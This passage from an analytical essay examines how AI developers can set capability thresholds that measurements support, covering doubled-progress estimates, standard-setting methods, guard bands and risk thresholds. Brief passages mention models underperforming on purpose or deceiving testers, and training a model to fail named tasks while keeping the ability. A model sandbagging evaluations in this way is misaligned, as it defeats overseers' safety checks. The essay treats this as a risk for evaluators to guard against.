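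| Scale on which baseline progress is steady | Index score after two more baseline years | Does 159 reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Index, x | 160 | no, by 1 point |
| 2^(x/5) | about 147 | yes, by 12 points |
| ln(x − 120) | 200 | no, by 41 points |

The actual model scores 159 in every row, so whether Anthropic has met the threshold depends on the assumption about steadiness.

One reply is that past progress could show us the shape of the baseline. Suppose models had gained 10 points a year for a decade. We would expect a score of about 160 after two more years, whichever scale we plotted the scores on, because a straight line on the index becomes a curve on the other scales and we would extend that curve. This kind of forecast requires a regular pattern over time, but not equal intervals of capability.

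That works when the record is long, but METR's baseline covers only 19 months, from March 2024 to October 2025. A two-year projection would be longer than the record itself. The period includes few models, and their scores are uncertain, so a gentle curve up or down might fit about as well as a straight line. Data from before 2024 doesn't help much, because progress on the public index seems to have changed pace in spring 2024.

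### How much of the doubling has to come from AI

METR estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which easily satisfies the condition that AI be responsible for a substantial part of it. But the first baseline, progress without significant AI contributions, may make the threshold harder to meet.

The rate of 1.9 is 0.9 above the earlier rate. If AI caused 80% of that excess, other factors caused the remaining 0.18, so without AI, Anthropic would have been improving its models at 1.18 times the earlier rate. Its actual pace is only 1.6 times that. With the same 80% share, the total speed-up would have to reach about 2.7 before the pace was double what it would have been without AI. So if a doubling has to hold against both baselines, METR's central estimate falls short of one of them. The 80% is a guess, and METR calls the judgement substantially uncertain, so this calculation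 can't show that Anthropic was wrong, only that "twice as fast as before" and "twice as fast as without AI" are different claims.

METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If those months count toward the second baseline, the fastest extended progress without AI, that baseline rises and the ratio falls. The word "extended" suggests that a few months would not be enough, but it doesn't specify a minimum length.

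Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published version and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This is reasonable if we compare the last year with the period before it and count "about twice" as doubling. A stricter reader could conclude the opposite from the same evidence, since 1.9 is below 2 and the figure for all developers, 1.4, is well below it.

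### From doubled progress to researcher labour

Cotra's main argument, made in three steps, is that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers themselves much more than twice as fast.

The first separates better methods from more computing power. Effective compute is the product of training compute and the savings from better methods. If AI improves only the methods, they have to supply all of the extra growth. By the earlier estimates, training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year and methods contribute a factor of 6, so effective compute grows by a factor of about 25. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, a factor of about 600. Training compute still contributes a factor of only 4.1, so methods have to contribute about 150 instead of 6. On a logarithmic scale, that is 2.8 times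 as fast. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, widened to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and this is the second step. Cotra uses a simple formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, in which

rate of finding better methods = constant × labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a).

Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter about equally, so a is one half. If experiment compute doesn't change, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up. Finding methods at 2 to 3 times the rate then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

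The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. In the past, companies offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips. When progress doubles, the easy ideas run out faster, but the number of researchers keeps growing at about the old rate. AI therefore has to provide a growing multiple to sustain the doubled pace. Cotra guesses that the required multiple reaches about 10 after several months, and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

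Cotra is comparing each researcher now to one who lives through ten working days for every day that passes outside. This differs from having the output of a team of ten, since ten people working together get in each other's way. Anthropic probably couldn't have produced this effect by hiring any number of people.

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. The table shows the labour multiple after the first two steps, using the growth rates above and assuming that AI-assisted labour caused all of the acceleration.

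| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in finding methods | Labour multiple if a = 0.7 | If a = 0.5 | If a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 6 |
| 1.9 (AECI) | 2.6 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 24 |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 4.2 | 7.8 | 18 | about 120 |

Uncertainty about the pace grows at each step, and the result also depends on how the index is spaced, because the calculation begins with a ratio of slopes. The formula may also be wrong in ways that no choice of a would fix. If AI helps researchers choose better experiments, they can learn more from the same chips, and the labour multiple could be smaller. On the other hand, in the formula extra labour can make up for scarce chips without limit, but if some discoveries need large experiments, no amount of extra thinking would be enough.

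Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff that the company's internal models make them about 12 times faster. The match is surprisingly close, as Cotra says, but it is weak evidence, because people have overestimated such gains before and the calculation could have fit a reported gain of 5 or 20 times almost as easily.

Anthropic's clarification in April mattered because doubling researchers' productivity falls well short of doubling the pace of AI progress. By the same calculation, if researchers become twice as productive and a is one half, they find better methods about 1.4 times as fast. With training compute growing as before, capabilities then improve only about 1.2 times as fast. In the small staff survey about Opus 4.6, which was released in the same month as version 3.0, the median answer was already a doubling of productivity. If Anthropic had defined the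 threshold as doubled productivity and accepted that answer, it would have met the threshold in the month it published it.

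## Setting a threshold that the measurements can support

A threshold doesn't need a ratio scale. Someone buying a watch can insist on glass that quartz won't scratch, even though a hardness ranking doesn't show how many times harder the glass is than quartz. The rule works because scratch tests reliably rank materials about as hard as quartz, and because quartz is common in sand and dust. The buyer also needs a rule for doubtful cases, such as rejecting any glass with a faint mark.

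An AI capability threshold needs measurements that reliably rank systems near it, a reason for setting it at that level, and a rule for what to do when a measurement could be wrong.

### Placing the cut

Licensing boards face the same problem when they choose a pass mark, a task that test developers call standard setting. In *Setting Performance Standards*, Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) explain that a panel of experts translates a policy decision into a score, because the score scale has no existing boundary between competent and incompetent candidates. The panel works from a written description of acceptable performance, ideally prepared beforehand by a separate committee. It then recommends a pass mark, and the board decides whether to adopt it.

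In the widely used Angoff method, experts imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. The sum of these chances is the pass mark. To adapt this to AI, a panel of security experts could imagine a system that is only just able to break into a typical hospital's network without expert help. Suppose they estimate its chances of success on five test tasks at 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 10%. These add up to 2.8 tasks out of five, so the threshold would be 56%.

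In the bookmark method, the experts get the questions ordered from easiest to hardest. They mark the place where the borderline candidate's chance of success falls below a set level, usually 67%. In the security example, the mark would go between the second and third tasks. The threshold could then be a success rate of at least 67% on the tasks before the mark. This threshold doesn't require a numerical scale of capability.

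Some boards use 50% instead of 67%, which would put the mark one task later. Boards that use the Rasch model to convert the mark into an ability score allow for this by adding 0.708 units under the 67% rule and nothing under the 50% rule. But the two rules lead to the same pass mark only if the experts adjust their marks to the percentage. Cizek and colleagues leave open whether people can do this well.

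The choice of method can matter a lot. In *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2018), the same six experts used four methods to set a pass mark for the same 250 questions. They defined a just-competent person as someone on the first day of work after getting the licence.

| Method | What the experts judged | Pass mark | Candidates who would fail |
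|---|---|---|---|
| Angoff | chance of success on each question | 71.3% | 37.0% |
| Bookmark | the hardest question a just-competent person would get right | 64.5% | 22.6% |
| Ebel | success rates for groups of questions, sorted by difficulty and relevance | 62.2% | 20.3% |
| Hofstee | acceptable ranges for the pass mark and the failure rate | 62.0% | 20.3% |

Of the 2,622 candidates, 377 would have passed under the bookmark method and failed under the Angoff method. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* points out that there is no "gold standard" to show which mark is right. A different panel might also have chosen different marks. A company that sets an AI threshold this way should therefore use at least two methods and publish the result of each. If a system scores between the marks, the experts' judgement hasn't settled whether it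 is dangerous.

Experts may also find it harder to imagine a borderline AI system than a borderline student, because they have met many students and because an AI system may solve a hard task while failing an easy one. Evidence about outcomes helps, and Cizek and colleagues quote professional standards that recommend using it when feasible. Suppose four existing systems score 30%, 45%, 60% and 70% on the security tasks, and only the last two manage to break into a realistic copy of a hospital network. The order of the scores is then enough to place the cut between 45% and 60%.

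The same professional standards say that the pass mark for a licence should depend on what the job requires, and that nobody should adjust it to control how many people pass. Likewise, an AI company shouldn't move a threshold just because its next model is about to cross it, though new evidence about what makes a system dangerous can be a good reason to do so.

### Stating the test conditions

A system's score can be above the threshold under one set of conditions and below it under another. Suppose a system breaks into 20% of the test networks with $10 of computing per network, 45% with $100 and 60% with $1,000. It exceeds a 50% threshold only with the largest of these budgets. Tools and working methods also affect the score. Without written reasoning, for example, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of only about three minutes.

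Running the test more often doesn't remove such differences. In a simplified version of a formula from Jo and Wilson,

score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error.

Repeated runs average out only the last term. The other effects stay the same as long as the conditions do. Most benchmarks word each question only one way, but testers can reduce the effect of wording by writing several versions of each task. The threshold has to specify which settings and tools count.

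Safety policies usually call for elicitation, testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, seven of the twelve companies with policies had committed to it by December 2025. OpenAI, for instance, tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, using its most capable settings and the best available supporting software. The EU's Code of Practice also asks companies to minimise the risk that a model performs badly on purpose or otherwise deceives its testers.

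Testers can always try harder, so a threshold also needs a limit on effort. Microsoft's policy ties that limit to the resources of the attackers Microsoft is worried about. If those attackers could spend $1,000 per network, the system in the example is over the threshold. For automated AI research, the user to worry about is the AI company itself, so the test should allow everything its researchers have, including internal tools and large computing budgets.

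Even a thorough test can become outdated without any change to the model, because people invent better ways of using it. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any one test as a lower bound on what a model could do. A threshold should specify when the company must retest a model, such as when it adds new tools or lets users retrain the model.

### Checking the verdict on other scales

Once the threshold is set, we can check whether the result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours, taking logarithms changes the threshold and every system's value, but the same systems remain above it. The same is true for any other transformation that preserves order.

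Averages can fail this check. Suppose a company acts when a model's average score on two tests exceeds 50, and a model scores 20 and 90. The average is 55, so the company acts. Now replace every score x, including the cut, with 10√x:

| Scale | First test | Second test | Average | Cut | Over the cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, x | 20 | 90 | 55 | 50 | yes |
| Rescaled, 10√x | 44.7 | 94.9 | 69.8 | 70.7 | no |

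If the scores are only ordinal measures of danger, there is no reason to prefer the first row to the second. The company could avoid the problem by acting when either score exceeds 50, or only when both do, because each rule gives the same result on both scales. The choice between these rules should depend on whether one of the two abilities would be dangerous without the other.

Changing the metric is a harder check, because a new metric can change the order of the models. A model can have a longer time horizon than a reference model at a 50% success rate but a shorter one at 80%. The intended use may show which measure matters. An attacker who can try repeatedly may not need a reliable system, while a company that lets a system run its servers unsupervised does. If there is no good reason to prefer either measure, the cautious rule is to treat the threshold as crossed when the model crosses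 it on either one.

Doubled progress is a poor threshold because whether a system meets it depends on how the index is spaced. Estimates such as 1.9 and 1.97 are also too close to 2 to show reliably which side of the threshold they fall on. A company could instead set the threshold at a system that completes, without help, half of a secret set of research projects that each took one of its researchers a month in 2024. Rescaling the index would not change the result, and testers could apply the rule in a few weeks if the systems work quickly. However, the test would measure only what AI can do in research, so the company would have to argue separately that this makes progress dangerously fast.

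### Connecting the cut to harm

A panel can identify which score corresponds to breaking into a hospital's network, but not how much risk of such a break-in is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends starting with a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. The company then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to the harm, and looks for the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

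Suppose a company decides that its system may add at most a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a severe biological attack. It estimates that 20 groups a year will attempt one and that its safeguards will keep 90% of them from using the system, which leaves two. The system may then raise each remaining group's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points. If better safeguards kept out 99% of the groups, the limit would be 0.5 points, so the company could allow a more capable system at the same risk.

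Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they limit risk itself, which is what people care about. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for biology and hacking may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Risk thresholds let it compare the two in the same unit, such as expected deaths. If the company chooses the limit before it tests the model, it also has less room to decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable.

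They advise stating the limit as an absolute increase in risk, not as a percentage of the existing risk. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths would be a disaster, but a 5% rise in shark attack deaths would be hard to notice.

The main difficulty is estimating the probabilities. If 200 groups attempt an attack instead of 20, the limit in the example falls from 0.05 points to 0.005, and nobody has good data on how many groups would try. Even 0.05 points is too small to test, because evaluators would need about 6,000 attempts that all fail to be 95% confident that a chance of success is below 0.05%. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers.

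Companies also have an incentive to underestimate risk. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that no assessor controls the final number. This doesn't protect against an error that all the assessors share. If there are five stages and each estimate is half of what it should be, multiplying them gives a result 32 times too low.

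Other industries set numerical limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. But aviation has long records of accidents, and even well-established limits differ widely. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

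They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model. This seems right for now. A risk estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more can't determine exactly where to set a capability threshold, but it can show that one threshold is far too loose compared with another, or that a company has left out an important route to harm.

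### Guard bands

Inspectors often have to decide whether a product is within a legal limit using instruments that aren't perfectly accurate. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), sets out rules for this. The simplest is to accept every item that measures within the limit. If an item measures almost exactly at the limit, this decision has about a 50% chance of being wrong. Inspectors can reduce the chance of the more serious mistake by setting the cutoff for measured values some distance from the limit. The interval between the cutoff and the limit is called a guard band.

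Which side of the limit the band should be on depends on which mistake is worse. Police need to be sure a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket, so their band is above the limit. If the limit is 100 km/h and the standard uncertainty of a radar reading is 2%, they need a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure. A manufacturer that has to prove its parts are small enough puts the band below the limit and rejects parts that measure within it. If the band is twice as wide as the standard uncertainty and errors follow a normal curve, an accepted part has at most a 2.3% chance of being too large.

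A safety threshold should usually be set below the level considered dangerous, just as a manufacturer sets a test limit stricter than the specification to allow for measurement error, because missing a dangerous system is worse than taking precautions too early. The margin also has to allow for delay, because AI systems, unlike manufactured parts, improve between tests.

Suppose a company wants tighter security in place before any of its systems reaches a time horizon of 40 hours. The true horizon could be up to 3.4 times the measured one. Horizons double every 105 days, and the company tests every 90 days.

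| Step | Calculation | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Level that matters | | 40 hours |
| Allow for measurement error | 40 / 3.4 | 11.8 hours |
| Allow for growth before the next test | 11.8 / 2^(90/105) | 6.5 hours |

The company should therefore act when it measures a horizon of about 6.5 hours. At that point the true horizon could already be 22 hours, and by the next test it could be 40 hours. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

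| Change to the example | Measured horizon at which to act |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5 hours |
| Tests every 30 days | 9.7 hours |
| True horizon at most 1.7 times the measured one | 13 hours |
| Horizons double every 60 days | 4.2 hours |
| Security takes another 60 days to install | 4.4 hours |

Acting early also lets a company rely on better measurements. The tasks METR had in May 2026 covered a horizon of 6.5 hours, but METR could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with them. A company that waited for a reading of 40 hours would therefore have been relying on an unreliable measurement.

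The error factor is the least certain part of the calculation. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's 95% interval was 4.2 times the estimate, and that interval doesn't cover every possible error. The rules in OIML's guide assume that inspectors have already corrected for known systematic errors, and that the quantity has essentially one true value. Stating the test conditions helps to meet the second assumption. But if the test tasks are unlike real attacks, the company doesn't know how large the resulting error is and will have to use judgement to allow for it.

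### Distances for early warning

Applying the 40-hour threshold only requires knowing whether a system is above or below it, but setting the guard band also requires knowing how far away it is. The calculation divides hours by an error factor and a growth factor, which is valid because hours are on a ratio scale. Levels on an ordinal rubric can't be divided this way. If a system is at level 3 and the threshold is level 4, the labels don't show whether reaching it will take one more model or several.

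Companies can measure the distance in computing power or time instead. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used both. A model needed a full assessment if its results on automated tests showed it was four times further along in effective compute than the last model fully assessed. It also needed one after six months' worth of retraining and better elicitation. The company measured these improvements in calendar time because it did not yet have a metric for their effect.

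When progress speeds up, the compute trigger brings the assessment forward, but the calendar trigger doesn't. If effective compute grows 25-fold a year, as earlier estimates imply, a fourfold increase takes about five months, so the two triggers nearly coincide. If progress becomes twice as fast, effective compute grows about 600-fold a year and the same increase takes two and a half months. However, effective compute depends on which older method is used for comparison, and a particular dangerous ability may increase much more or less than the growth in compute suggests.

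Another option is to use easier tasks as milestones. Suppose earlier systems could write a working exploit at least eight months before any system could break into a whole network. A company could start preparing for network break-ins when a new system writes its first exploit. This rule needs only the order of the tasks and the dates when systems first managed them. If the lag shrinks, the company will have less time to prepare, so it should plan for a shorter lag than the shortest on record.

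### Acting without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, without having shown that the model had crossed the threshold for them. The company had been able to rule out that earlier models would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, but it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4. It applied the safeguards as a precaution while it continued to study whether the model needed them.

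This followed from the policy's burden of proof. A model could keep the weaker protections only if tests showed that it was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so an unclear result meant stronger protections. The rule works like a guard band with no specified width, and another company could have looked at the same results and decided that the model was far enough below.

The precaution was possible because the safeguards were available. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the policy, stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken, including classifiers, controls on who can use a model, and security measures. Karnofsky also says that the highest security level in a classification by the research organisation RAND isn't currently possible. If a threshold required that level, a company that couldn't rule out having crossed the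 threshold would have to stop, because it couldn't put the required safeguards in place.

### False alarms, training for the test and selective reading

Critics can object that wide margins would trigger safeguards all the time. In the example with the 40-hour threshold, the company would act about nine months early if its measurements were right and the trend continued. Every new leading model during those months would also set off the alarm. If most alarms are false, people may start to ignore them.

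The company can limit this cost by starting with a less expensive response. In one of OIML's examples, a suspicious result when testing animals for a banned steroid leads to a confirmation test. Koessler and colleagues similarly suggest that crossing a threshold could first require more thorough evaluations or a report to the board or a regulator. The company could respond to a reading of 6.5 hours by starting monthly tests and preparing better security, then install that security at 9.7 hours, the level for monthly tests. This works only if the company can complete the preparations in time and install the security quickly. If even the best tests can't show that a model is safely below the cut, staging the response doesn't help, and the company has to choose between accepting the risk and paying for the safeguards.

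Another weakness of named tasks is that developers can train a model on them. This matters less for a dangerous ability than for a leaderboard score, because a model that learned to break into hospital networks by practising on them is still dangerous. The harder case is a model that has memorised the solutions to a few public tasks but can't solve new ones, because it would set off a false alarm. A company could also train a model to fail the named tasks without removing the underlying ability.

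Evaluators can handle both cases by keeping some tasks secret and replacing them regularly. Cizek and colleagues report that standards for testing people recommend estimating how many candidates would get the same result on another version of the test. For AI, a large gap between scores on the public and secret versions would be a warning sign, whichever score is higher. New tasks are expensive, though, and evaluators have to show that each new set is as hard as the old one, or the threshold will drift.

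A company could depend less on any one test by using several indicators, and the professional standards advise against basing a major decision about a student on a single score. But with several indicators, the company could more easily emphasise the convenient ones. Suppose each of five independent indicators gives a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real crossing 80% of the time.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a real crossing |
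|---|---|---|
| Act if any indicator is over its cut | 23% | 99.97% |
| Act if at least two are | 2.3% | 99.3% |
| Act only if all five are | less than 0.0001% | 33% |

If the company chooses the rule after seeing the results, it can justify either decision whenever the indicators disagree. It should therefore publish the indicators, their cutoffs and the rule for combining them before the tests. In this example, acting when any two indicators reach their cutoffs looks best, but real indicators share many of their errors, so the advantage over a single test would be smaller.

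Publishing the rule in advance doesn't stop the company from choosing indicators it expects to stay low, or from rewriting the rule for its next model. Examination boards have less of this problem because the candidates don't set the pass mark. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision on releasing a model and can accept the remaining risk. To prevent this problem, someone outside the company would have to approve the indicators and see all the results.
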